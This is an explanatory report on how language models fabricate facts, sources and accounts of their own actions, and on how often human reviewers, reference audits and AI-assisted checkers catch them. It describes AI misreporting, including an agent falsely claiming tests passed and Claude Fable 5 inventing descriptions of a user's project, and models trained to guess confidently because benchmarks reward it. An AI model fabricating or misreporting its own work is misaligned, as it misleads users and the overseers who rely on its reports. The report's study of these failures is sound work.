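# Replacing human review with automated independent checking of language-model fabrication

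## What is a fabrication, and who checks for it now?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, after training on a very large body of writing. Much of what such models write about the world is true, but some of it is fabricated. A fabrication is a claim that a model presents as fact but that has no basis, such as a reference to a book nobody wrote or a ruling no court gave.

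"Hallucination" is the more common word, and some researchers prefer "confabulation", a term from neurology for false memories that some patients report without meaning to deceive. People use all three words for much the same thing, though they use "hallucination" most loosely. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, starts from the usual definition, plausible but nonfactual content, and includes errors ranging from logical contradictions to muddled dates. Several computer scientists dislike "hallucination" because it implies that software has a mind. "Fabrication" can also mislead, because in ordinary English it implies an intent to deceive, which the definition used here does not require.

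A fabrication is a claim that a model makes without any basis, so a lucky guess counts as one even though it is correct. An error repeated from an encyclopedia does not count, because the claim has a source. Tests of models mostly count wrong answers, so they include the repeated error and miss the lucky guess.

In this report, the generator is the model whose output is checked. The checker is the person, ordinary program or second model that accepts or rejects the generator's claims.

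### Four kinds

The most notorious kind of fabrication is the invented source. A user once asked ChatGPT about the religious scholar Harold Coward's "idea of dynamic canonicity", which was a false premise, and the chatbot produced the title and argument of a nonexistent book by Coward on the subject. When the user pressed the point, the chatbot's replies still described the book as real.

A model can also cite a real source for something that isn't in it. In 2023 ChatGPT summarised a genuine lawsuit, which an American gun-rights group had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. According to the summary, the suit accused a radio host named Mark Walters of embezzlement. It did not. (Walters sued OpenAI for defamation and lost.)

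A fabrication can also be a false statement with no source attached. Air Canada's support chatbot gave a customer the wrong rule on bereavement fares, under which one could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's real policy did not allow requests after booking.

The fourth kind of fabrication is a model's false report of its own actions. It appeared with agents, which are models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. For example, a coding agent might report that "all tests pass" when the machine's log contains no test run.

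Each kind of fabrication requires different evidence to detect. A catalogue search exposes an invented book, but a real book cited for a claim it doesn't support passes that search, and somebody has to read it to find the error. The checker has to compare a false fact with the world, or some record of it, and a false report with the log. Cossio classifies fabrication differently, calling output "intrinsic" if it contradicts the text in front of the model and "extrinsic" if it contradicts the training data or reality. An intrinsic error would be a summary saying the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the article says the regulator approved it. The distinction matters to engineers looking for a cause, but less to a checker, who has to open the article either way.

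### Why false claims sound like true ones

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each time computing probabilities for the next token from the text so far. It produces real and invented dates by this same procedure. For example, a model trained on thousands of biographies gives a high probability to a day and month after the words "born on". If a minor official's actual birthday barely appeared in training, the model will write a different one, and the sentence will be just as well formed.

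In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue on statistical grounds that when nothing in the training data separates true statements from false ones, a classifier sorting them makes errors, and a model that has to generate such statements will too. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which reviews the competing explanations, interprets the result to mean that the error rate in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets a minimum for the rate of confident falsehoods.

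That explains fabrication in the raw model. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues attribute the limited success of this training to how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a guess has a chance *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores better however small *p* is. If each wrong answer instead lost a point, the average for guessing would be *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, which is above zero only when *p* is more than one half. Most leaderboards use the first rule, so developers who want good scores have a reason to train models to guess.

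Human raters also push models toward fabrication. After pretraining, developers usually tune a model on people's preferences between answers, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Tuning then rewards a plausible invention more than an admission of ignorance. Using another model as the rater makes this worse, according to the same paper. The confident tone probably comes more from this tuning than from the statistics of pretraining.

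Still, models have at least a partial internal signal of their own uncertainty, though it often doesn't show in what they write. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models gave reasonably accurate estimates of how likely their own multiple-choice and true-or-false answers were to be correct. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced circuits inside the company's model Claude that make it decline questions by default and that switch off when it has enough information to answer. Sometimes a familiar name switched them off even though Claude lacked the facts, and it then produced a fabrication.

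Cossio sets out a proof of a much stronger claim, that no model can ever be free of fabrication. The proof comes from a 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues. They list the models, at every stage of their training, as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, and the possible inputs as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂. They then define the truth, *f*, so that *f*(*s*ᵢ) always differs from *h*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ). Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one input.

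The proof is valid, but it shows less than people claim. The mathematician constructs its "truth" specifically to make the models fail, and the theorem gives no figure for how often a real model fails on real questions. It also counts anything other than the single right answer as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". The theorem supports only the need for help from outside the model, and Cossio's own list of such help includes knowledge bases and guardrails (rules that block certain outputs) as well as people. It does not by itself support Cossio's conclusion that people must keep overseeing models in critical uses.

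### How often it happens

If the way tests are marked is the problem, a test that deducts marks for wrong answers should show it. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks commercial models, has such a test, called *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Its factual questions cover law, health, business, software and other fields, and models lose no marks for declining to answer.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate" alongside the score. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all responses that were not correct, whether wrong, partial or declined. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right and declined or partly answered the rest, not that half of all its answers are false.

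In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for the newer Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures are for the models at maximum reasoning effort.

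For three of these models the firm's published scores are enough to work out what happened on every 100 questions. (The correct share for Opus 5.5 comes from working back from its overall score, and all the figures are rounded.)

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |
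| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |

The last column matters most for a checker. Opus 5.5 answers more questions correctly than either Gemini model, but about one in five of the answers it gives is false. The questions are deliberately hard and test recall, so the share of false answers is presumably lower in everyday use.

Better models haven't ended the problem, because answering more questions correctly and declining to answer the rest are separate skills, and a developer can improve one while the other gets worse. On the same test, Carbon's accuracy was ten points higher than Argon's, but its hallucination rate was also higher. GPT-6.2 Astra is second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy, but its hallucination rate is nine points higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

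### The person at the end

Checking is usually left to the user. The developer publishes a notice that the model makes mistakes and that users should verify anything important. Meta included an early one, "Outputs may be unreliable!", with Galactica, a model for scientific writing that it released in November 2022 and withdrew two days later. The organisation that uses the model then has a named person sign off the result, such as a lawyer for a brief or an engineer for code.

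That person is the last line of defence, meaning the last to check the claim before anyone acts on it. Any error they miss can come to light only through its consequences. Who holds this position depends on the order of events, not on skill or the time available. A junior lawyer with ten minutes to spare is the last line of defence if the brief goes to court when she closes the file, even if colleagues have read it before her.

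Deloitte's report for the Australian government illustrates what happens when that check fails. The firm delivered it in July 2025 for a fee of A$440,000. The report cited academic sources that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The errors came out in October, and Deloitte supplied a corrected version and agreed to refund part of the fee. An invented reference in a published paper has likewise got past its author and usually the referees.

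Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer that no person had checked, and the customer relied on it. The error surfaced in a case before a Canadian tribunal, which ordered the airline to pay damages in February 2024. The tribunal rejected the defence that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

### Three rates

The protection a checker gives depends on three numbers. Prevalence is the share of claims reaching the checker that are fabricated. The miss rate is the share of fabricated claims that the checker accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that it rejects.

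Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 claims, with a fabrication prevalence of 5%, a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Of the 50 fabrications, the reviewer rejects 40 and accepts 10. Of the 950 true claims, the reviewer accepts 855 and rejects 95. Fabrications therefore make up 10 of the 865 accepted claims, or about 1.2%, and 40 of the 135 rejected claims, or about 30%.

In general, with prevalence *p*, miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *a*, the fabricated share of accepted claims is

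*pm* / [*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)]

and the fabricated share of rejected claims is

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

The reviewer in the example cuts the fabricated share from 5% to 1.2% but also rejects 95 true claims. Seven in ten rejections are mistakes, even though the reviewer wrongly rejects only one true claim in ten, because true claims outnumber fabrications by nineteen to one.

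When a better generator produces fewer fabrications, the same reviewer's approvals become more reliable and its rejections less reliable. At 20% prevalence, roughly the share of false answers from Opus 5.5 on AA-Omniscience, 5.3% of what the reviewer accepts is fabricated, and two-thirds of its rejections are correct. At 1% prevalence, only 0.2% of what it accepts is fabricated, but it raises about twelve false alarms for each fabrication it catches.

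People sign documents, though, and a document contains many claims. At the original rates, each claim has a 1% chance of being both fabricated and accepted (5% times 20%). For a report with 100 claims, the chance that at least one fabrication gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, if misses are independent. In practice misses probably cluster, because a tired or rushed reviewer will pass several fabrications in a row. More reports would then have no accepted fabrications, but the others would have more of them on average.

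## Why do people catch fabrications that the model lets through?

A language model without a search tool can't look up a reference it has just written. If a user asks whether the reference is real, the model answers from the same training that produced the reference. People have several advantages, some much more important than others. They can search a catalogue, phone the supposed author or recall something the model was never given. They also notice contradictions, make different mistakes from a model's, and may have to answer for what they sign.

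### Going outside the text

In August 2026 the Nova Scotia Court of Appeal dismissed a father's appeal against orders on parenting time and child support in Arbuckle v. Tanner. The case depended on a transcript of the trial, which the court's rules required him to order from a certified court reporter. He certified that he had done so, but he had produced it with several AI tools, according to Mach (2026), in *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant’s appeal after he blames AI*.

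Lynn Connors, a lawyer for the child's mother, noticed that the father's transcript was incomplete, and the court let him file another. The new one carried a certification in a real transcriber's name. Connors had ordered her own transcript from a different service, and she found 39 discrepancies between the two. According to the law firm Gardiner Roberts' *Litigant’s Misuse Of AI Significantly Contributes To Dismissal Of His Unperfected Appeal* (2026), the father's version included testimony that the witness never gave and left out whole exchanges between the judge and the lawyers. Connors then contacted the transcriber, who said she had neither prepared nor certified it.

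She needed both steps because the second transcript revealed the false testimony but not who had prepared the first transcript. The transcriber could say the certificate wasn't theirs, but didn't need to know what the witnesses had said to do so.

The judges might well have missed the problem on their own. Justice Robin Gogan called the filing "non-compliance well disguised as compliance". She wrote that "but for diligent counsel" the appeal could have gone ahead on an inaccurate record, in a passage quoted by LIANS, which insures Nova Scotia's lawyers. The father's written argument already cited the transcript 24 times.

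The fabrication wasn't purely the model's. The father blamed the AI for copying a certification from a genuine transcript on his computer, but he knew he hadn't ordered the transcript he had certified. Gogan wrote that the case was "not about a rogue AI tool". But Connors's checks would have worked the same way whether the false passages came from the software or the father.

Maxim Topaz, a nursing professor at Columbia University, was using an AI app to polish a paper when the app inserted a citation to research that did not exist. Topaz had studied AI for 15 years but didn't spot it. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that the citation passed several layers of peer review before an editor caught it. According to *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026), the journal's query reached Topaz a few weeks after he submitted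 the paper. The reviewers had seen the same citation as the editor. Whatever made the editor suspicious, only a search could establish that the cited work didn't exist.

### Knowing what nobody told the model

Sometimes the outside source is the reader's own memory. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2026) describes a published paper that cited a nonexistent article under the name of one of the site's co-founders. He knew without checking a database that he hadn't written it. The transcriber in Arbuckle v. Tanner likewise knew which jobs she had done.

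This kind of knowledge is decisive, but it helps only if the claim reaches the one person who has it. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how Sarah Richardson, an academic, was surprised to learn of an invented citation involving her own work when the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to her about it.

More people have general knowledge of a subject, and it can be enough to raise a doubt. Koyama (2026), in *The New Age of Academic Fraud*, describes a paper submitted to *Explorations in Economic History* about the effect of textile factories on the Ottoman elections of 1918, which never took place. The paper had a sensible question and a recognisable statistical method, and Koyama was about to send it to referees when he wondered whether the Ottoman Empire had held elections that year.

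Koyama then gave Claude the paper to check whether its authors had merely got a date wrong. Claude found that every regression controlled for distance to Petrograd and to Moscow. The paper was describing the Russian election of late 1917 as if it had happened in another empire. A person's knowledge led to this catch, but a model supplied much of the diagnosis. Historical knowledge of this sort is also available to a model, unlike the transcriber's knowledge of her own work.

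### Noticing a contradiction

On September 3, 2026, Luis Sánchez was using Claude Fable 5 to help write a paper about how well models answer questions from large folders of documents. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the model produced accurate tables from his result files and, in the same session, gave three false or unfounded accounts of his project.

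The model wrote that one script generated the study's hardest questions, those that need several linked look-ups, and that the paper had no way of testing such questions. Both claims were false. It also ranked the attacks that a hostile reviewer might make, based on a design it had not checked. Sánchez saw no difference in tone between these claims and the correct numbers.

He became suspicious because the model's descriptions of the experiment were inconsistent. He challenged them, then opened the source files. Fable 5 then wrote, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." By the session's timestamps, this was about 50 minutes after the first fabrication.

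Sánchez could tell from the contradiction that something was wrong, but he needed the files to find out what. The model's admission that it had invented the statements is weak evidence by comparison, and the reason it gave, "to sound complete", is another unsupported claim from the same source.

Sánchez didn't have access to anything special either. The session ran in Claude Code, which lets the model open files on the user's machine, and Fable 5 had evidently used the result files to make its tables. It could presumably have opened the script as well, but only Sánchez looked at it. This is one episode, as he stresses, so it doesn't show how often Fable 5 or any other model fabricates.

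In Williams v. State, a July 2026 Indiana appeal, the judges noticed errors in the official transcript because it contradicted what they knew about trials. The transcript attributed the prosecution's closing argument to the trial judge and an objection to the bailiff, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Notes Apparent AI-Generated Errors in Court Reporter's Transcript* (2026). The appeal judges knew that bailiffs don't object to questions, and they inferred from the types of error that someone had probably used AI. They were still able to decide the appeal, although they could say only that the defendant had "presumably" made the objection. Contradictions would not have alerted them to invented testimony that fitted the rest of the trial.

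### Making different mistakes

Connors's comparison in Nova Scotia also depended on how the two transcripts were produced. A human transcriber mishears words and drops lines, but is very unlikely to invent the same testimony as an AI tool, so passages on which the two transcripts agree are probably right. Where they differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The father argued that the testimony he relied on matched the audio recording in substance, and the recording would settle a dispute over any particular line.

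If Connors had run the same AI tools on the same files, her transcript might have repeated some of the errors. Many people take a similar risk when they ask a chatbot to check itself. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students how they identify fabrications, in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*. Of the comments that described verification, 30% involved going back to the same model to repeat the question, request a source or ask how confident it was.

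Repeating a question can help catch fabrications. One student in the survey reasoned that an answer that changes each time is probably a guess, which is often correct. But repetition doesn't expose a false answer that stays the same, and other students complained of models that persisted in their errors. Asking a model how confident it is isn't much better. When Sánchez had six leading models search a cluttered folder, they rated their confidence at 80 or more out of 100 for 72% of their wrong answers. That share fell to about half under revised grading.

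### Answering for the result

A stake in the outcome gives people a reason to look for fabrications, though they still have to do the checking. In McCormick v. Texakoma, a dispute over unwanted phone calls in a Texas federal court, the plaintiff's lawyer filed a response containing a fictitious case and fictitious quotations. The defence pointed them out, and the judge ordered her to appear in person with copies of the cases she had cited. This made her compare her filing with the cases, which nobody on her side had done properly. National Law Review's *HOLY SANCTIONS!* recounts that she produced what she called the correct case, but the quotations weren't in it. The judge sanctioned her in June 2026.

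There, as in Nova Scotia, the person responsible for the document let the fabrication through and the opponent caught it. LIANS concluded from Arbuckle v. Tanner that lawyers should check their opponents' documents as well as their own. An opponent who stands to lose is probably about as motivated as a checker can be. But most model output, such as an internal market summary, has no opponent hoping to prove it false.

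Fabrications can reach the final document even after a reviewer has caught them. In *If your AI risk register says ‘human review’, send it back*, Karl Hopkins, who works on risk in the British public sector, describes a Florida case in which a lawyer told an appeal court that he had found and removed invented authorities from an AI draft, but the uncorrected draft went to the court anyway. Hopkins argues that an approval should therefore apply to one specific version of a document.

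### How users say they notice

Court cases and journal submissions are unusual settings. For everyday use, *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people online, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, with open and multiple-choice questions. Of the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had encountered a fabrication, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure.

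Of the people who had encountered a fabrication, 58% said they recognized it by its poor content, such as inconsistent or wrong answers, and 5% mentioned intuition or common sense. 38% of users said they always verified a model's answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did.

People who check only some answers matter most here. One wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". That person would never check a fabrication that reads well against a source. The students whom Shoufan and Esmaeil surveyed often worked in a similar way. 54% of their comments described judging the answer by its feel, and only about a third mentioned checking it against anything outside the model. Their warning signs also conflicted, with some students distrusting answers that were too general and others distrusting answers that were too detailed.

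Neither survey can show how well people detect fabrications, because people can report only the ones they noticed. Someone who had caught one obvious fabrication and accepted twenty convincing ones would honestly say that fabrications are easy to recognise. As one of Ryser and colleagues' participants put it, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected".

The figures for checking are doubtful too. Some people who said they always verified a model's output also admitted relying on its summaries uncritically. The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email. They also showed participants an example of a fabrication, and at least two trusted ChatGPT less afterwards. The researchers suggest comparing such answers with chat logs, which would record some of what people actually do.

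### Plausibility and comparison

Review can mean two different methods. One is to judge whether a text is coherent and looks authentic. The other is to compare a claim with something the generator did not write, such as a library catalogue, a second transcript, a script or the memory of the person named. Hopkins makes this point about Arbuckle v. Tanner: "Nobody spotted it by staring harder at the same document."

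Reading for plausibility is a weak check because models write false claims as fluently as true ones. Topaz led an audit of references in biomedical papers. The fabricated ones typically matched the paper's topic, followed the correct format, named real researchers and gave believable years, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. In one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references checked were fake, and all 18 fitted the paper's narrow surgical subject.

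A feeling that something is off has some use, because nobody has time to look up everything. Koyama and Sánchez both began with such a feeling. But it can only select claims for checking, and it tends to select the badly made ones.

A checker can compare a claim with a source only if the source exists, the checker can open it, and it bears on the claim. A citation alone doesn't guarantee any of this. Sánchez therefore asks for what he calls a receipt, a pointer to a specific passage that a third party can look up. When no outside record exists, as with an unrecorded private conversation, a reviewer may have little to go on except plausibility.

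This comparison doesn't have to be done by hand. In ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Topaz said that the core of his audit was a yes-or-no check of whether each cited paper existed, using four databases and no AI judgement. His team ran it on 97.1 million references. An automated replacement for human review has to do this kind of check. A second model that only reads the generator's answer and rates how convincing it sounds would automate the part of human review that already fails.

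## How many fabrications get past human reviewers?

There is no general figure for how often human reviewers miss fabrications, because outside experiments the ones they catch usually leave no trace. Some researchers have searched published papers for invented references. Others have given professionals false claims or wrong advice and counted how often the professionals accepted it.

### Invented references in 2.5 million papers

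Fake references are the easiest fabrications to count, because a cited work either exists or doesn't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to August 2025. Most of the papers were preprints, which are posted online before a journal has reviewed them, from arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The rest were a random tenth of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical papers.

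The team's software extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in wording. This matched 95.1% of references. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched. Many of those had badly extracted titles, and cleaning up the titles and searching again reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference if they found a clear match or several papers citing a work with the same title.

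A reference that fails every search may still be real, since it might come from an obscure journal or the software might have garbled it. The share of unmatched references stayed fairly steady until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and rose sharply from 2023. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier share as the ordinary error rate of the papers and the pipeline combined, and count only the excess as fabricated. Their method therefore estimates how many references are fabricated but doesn't identify which ones.

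By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. That came to about 12,700 fabricated references that month, nearly two-thirds of them in PubMed Central. Assuming the trends continued to December, the researchers estimate 146,932 for all of 2025.

They consider this a lower bound, and their method can miss some fabrications because the Google Scholar step accepts an invented reference as real if several papers have copied it. But the estimate would be too high if anything other than fabrication made references harder to match after 2022. The link with language models is fairly good evidence against that possibility. Across arXiv's subfields, the estimated rate of fabrication rises with the estimated use of models in writing (a correlation of 0.44), and the same holds from paper to paper.

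Most affected papers contain only a few bad references. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match grew by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match grew by only 0.018 points. The urology paper with 18 fakes among 30 references is therefore unusual, and a referee is much more likely to see one or two fabricated references among many real ones.

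### What moderators and journals removed

Zhao and colleagues also looked at two points where somebody might have stopped these references. The first was arXiv's moderation, in which volunteers and staff use automated screening tools to help decide what the site accepts.

The team found that fabricated references were 4.5 times as common in 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv as in accepted papers. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references passed moderation.

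Moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so that figure doesn't measure how often people miss fabrications they are looking for. They presumably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults. If both figures describe the same period, the rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all references but 21% of the fabricated ones. So general judgements of quality catch some fabrications, but only when the rest of the paper is bad enough to reject.

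The researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and checked the published versions in PubMed Central. They estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained, even after journal referees and editors had seen the work and the preprint authors had had another chance to check it.

This survival rate is also an imperfect measure of what peer review misses. It excludes preprints that journals turned down, so it doesn't count cases where a referee rejected a paper because of its fake references. Some of the 14.7% that disappeared may have been removed for unrelated reasons, since authors often rewrite reference lists in revision. If any of the unmatched references were genuine but obscure, journals had no reason to remove them, which would raise the survival rate. It is still the closest available estimate of peer review's miss rate, and it is very high.

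A biomedical journal's impact made a clear difference only at the extremes. The tenth of journals with the highest impact had markedly fewer fabricated references, and the lowest tenth had markedly more. Among the rest, the rate varied between 0.11% and 0.24% with no clear trend.

### Why a second audit found a twentieth as many

The second audit, led by Maxim Topaz, appeared in *The Lancet* in May 2026. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026) examined 2.5 million PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. It found 4,046 fabricated references among the 97.1 million it checked, in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

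Both audits show a steep rise, but they disagree greatly on its size. In the last quarter of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of the references were fabricated. The Cornell estimate for the same archive in August 2025 is 0.27%, about twenty times as high. The difference in dates can't explain the gap, because the rate was rising and the later Topaz figure should be the larger one.

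| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| References covered | Those that appear to be academic works | Those with a PubMed identifier |
| What counts as fabricated | The rise in unmatched titles above the pre-2023 level | A particular reference that is missing from four databases |
| Rate in PubMed Central, late 2025 | 0.27% | About 0.013% |

The main cause is probably the PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it lists. An invented article has no number of its own, so it could enter the *Lancet* audit only if the reference carried another paper's number, perhaps because a model had made up the number as well as the title. The software then compared the reference with the real record for that number and flagged the mismatch. Invented references with no number were among the 23% of references that the audit left out.

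Topaz and colleagues describe those exclusions as mostly websites, books and reports from outside the journals. The average paper had about 11 or 12 excluded references, and if only a little over 1% of these were invented, the total would match the Cornell rate.

The two teams also treated doubtful cases differently. The *Lancet* team put each mismatch through several filters to avoid false accusations. One filter used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to separate fabrications from sloppy formatting, so AI judgement affected which references reached the final database lookup, though not the lookup itself. If a reference turned up anywhere under a different identifier, the team recorded it as an error rather than a fabrication. The Cornell method does not classify individual references this way, and a real title that a model has garbled badly enough can add to its excess.

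In a blind check of 500 entries, three reviewers put the precision of the *Lancet* system at 91%, meaning about nine in ten of the references it labelled as fabricated really were. Its recall, the share of all fabrications it finds, is unknown, so the 4,046 are best read as a minimum of fairly certain cases. The Cornell figure is less reliable for any given reference but probably closer to the true total.

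Neither audit covers citations of real works that don't support the claims attributed to them. Zhao and colleagues consider these more common than invented titles and harder to detect.

### The catches that nobody counted

A published paper contains only the fabrications that everyone missed. If the author removed invented references before submitting, or after a referee spotted them, the final text shows no trace of them. Neither audit can therefore measure what share of fabrications human review as a whole misses.

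Any estimate of how many fabricated references people miss depends heavily on what share of references models supplied, which nobody knows. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments in which models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they wrote. Suppose that models supplied 2% of the references in biomedical papers and fabricated one in five of those. Then 0.4% of references would have started out fabricated, and a rate of 0.27% in published papers would mean that authors, referees and editors together missed about two-thirds of the fabrications. If models supplied 10% of the references instead, 2% would have started out fabricated, and the same published rate would mean that people missed only about one in seven.

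The bioRxiv comparison partly avoids this problem because it includes a count from before journal review. But that count comes after the authors have finished their own checks, and authors are best placed to notice a reference they have never read.

Readers seldom put things right after publication. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remained uncorrected.

### Experts who knew they were being tested

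Experiments can measure how many fabrications reviewers miss, because the researchers know which claims are false. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to check "deep research" reports, which are long literature surveys that a model writes after searching the web. The specialists were doctoral students in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering.

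The conditions favoured the reviewers. Each had published as first author in the area, wrote the research questions, and chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. They also knew that the work contained hidden tests and that they had to pass them to receive full pay.

About a quarter of the claims each student saw were test claims, some false and some true. The researchers made the false ones by altering sentences from real reports, for example by reversing cause and effect, dropping a qualification or attributing a finding to the wrong source. They based these changes on mistakes they had seen models make. For the true ones, they chose narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported.

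Working alone, the students judged 60.8% of the 143 test claims correctly, though they reported high confidence. Faulty questions don't explain the low score, because the students agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers when the researchers later revealed the test claims and how they had made them.

The score is worse than it looks, because 120 of the 143 claims were false, and anyone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84%. The students made 56 errors, of which at most 23 could have been true claims they wrongly rejected. They therefore accepted between 33 and 56 of the false claims, a miss rate of 28% to 47%.

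This result doesn't transfer directly to other kinds of review. Many of the planted errors were subtle distortions that no catalogue search would expose, so a reviewer checking whether references exist should do better. But about two in five claims in the benchmark's test set were false, counting both the planted errors and the models' own mistakes. Fabrications are much rarer in most work, and people tend to pay less attention when errors are rare.

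### Judging evidence that somebody else has found

The students then reviewed the same claims three more times with help from an AI agent. In each round, the agent gave a verdict on each claim and its evidence. If the verdict conflicted with the current answer, the student decided which was better supported, and that answer carried over to the next round. Huang and colleagues call the procedure Audit-then-Score because the experts correct a benchmark's answers before the researchers use it to score a model.

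The students' accuracy rose from 60.8% to 80.4% in the first of these rounds, then to 85.3% and finally to 90.9%. The agents also improved each round, and the last two were versions of the team's checker, DeepFact-Eval. The students had 13 errors left at the end, so they were missing at most 11% of the false claims.

The results of the first assisted round, converted here from percentages to numbers of claims, show how the students used the agent's evidence:

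| | Agent right | Agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student right when working alone | 64 stayed right | 19 stayed right, 4 became wrong |
| Student wrong when working alone | 32 became right, 8 stayed wrong | 16 stayed wrong |

The students accepted the agent's answer four times out of five when only the agent was right, and usually kept their own answer when only they were right. They seem to be much better at weighing evidence they are shown than at finding it in a large literature. However, they corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the agent had got wrong.

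Some of the improvement may have come from rereading the claims. By the last round the students had considered each disputed claim several times, and no comparison group reread the claims without an agent. The arrangement also depended on a fairly accurate agent, which was right on 104 of the 143 claims in the first assisted round, compared with 87 for the students.

### Trusting the machine's answer

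The four students' answers that went from right to wrong are examples of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's answer despite evidence against it. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*. The bias can lead people to act on wrong advice, or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. The second error matters whenever a person reviews only what software has flagged.

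The same review describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

The best recent trials with language models are also in medicine. Doctors have to accept or reject a confidently worded answer that may be false, which is similar to a reviewer's task, though a wrong diagnosis isn't always a fabrication.

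In *Trust or Verify*, according to NEJM Clinician, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave six fictitious cases to 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and let them consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with serious errors inserted. Those assigned to the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the course had not put them off using it.

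Random assignment makes it very likely that the errors caused the difference. But the comparison is between bad advice and good advice, so some of the gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the first group, not because errors harmed the second. Separating the two effects would require a third group that got no advice.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed every conversation, but the doctors could see its suggestions only in a randomly chosen set of cases. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those who couldn't.

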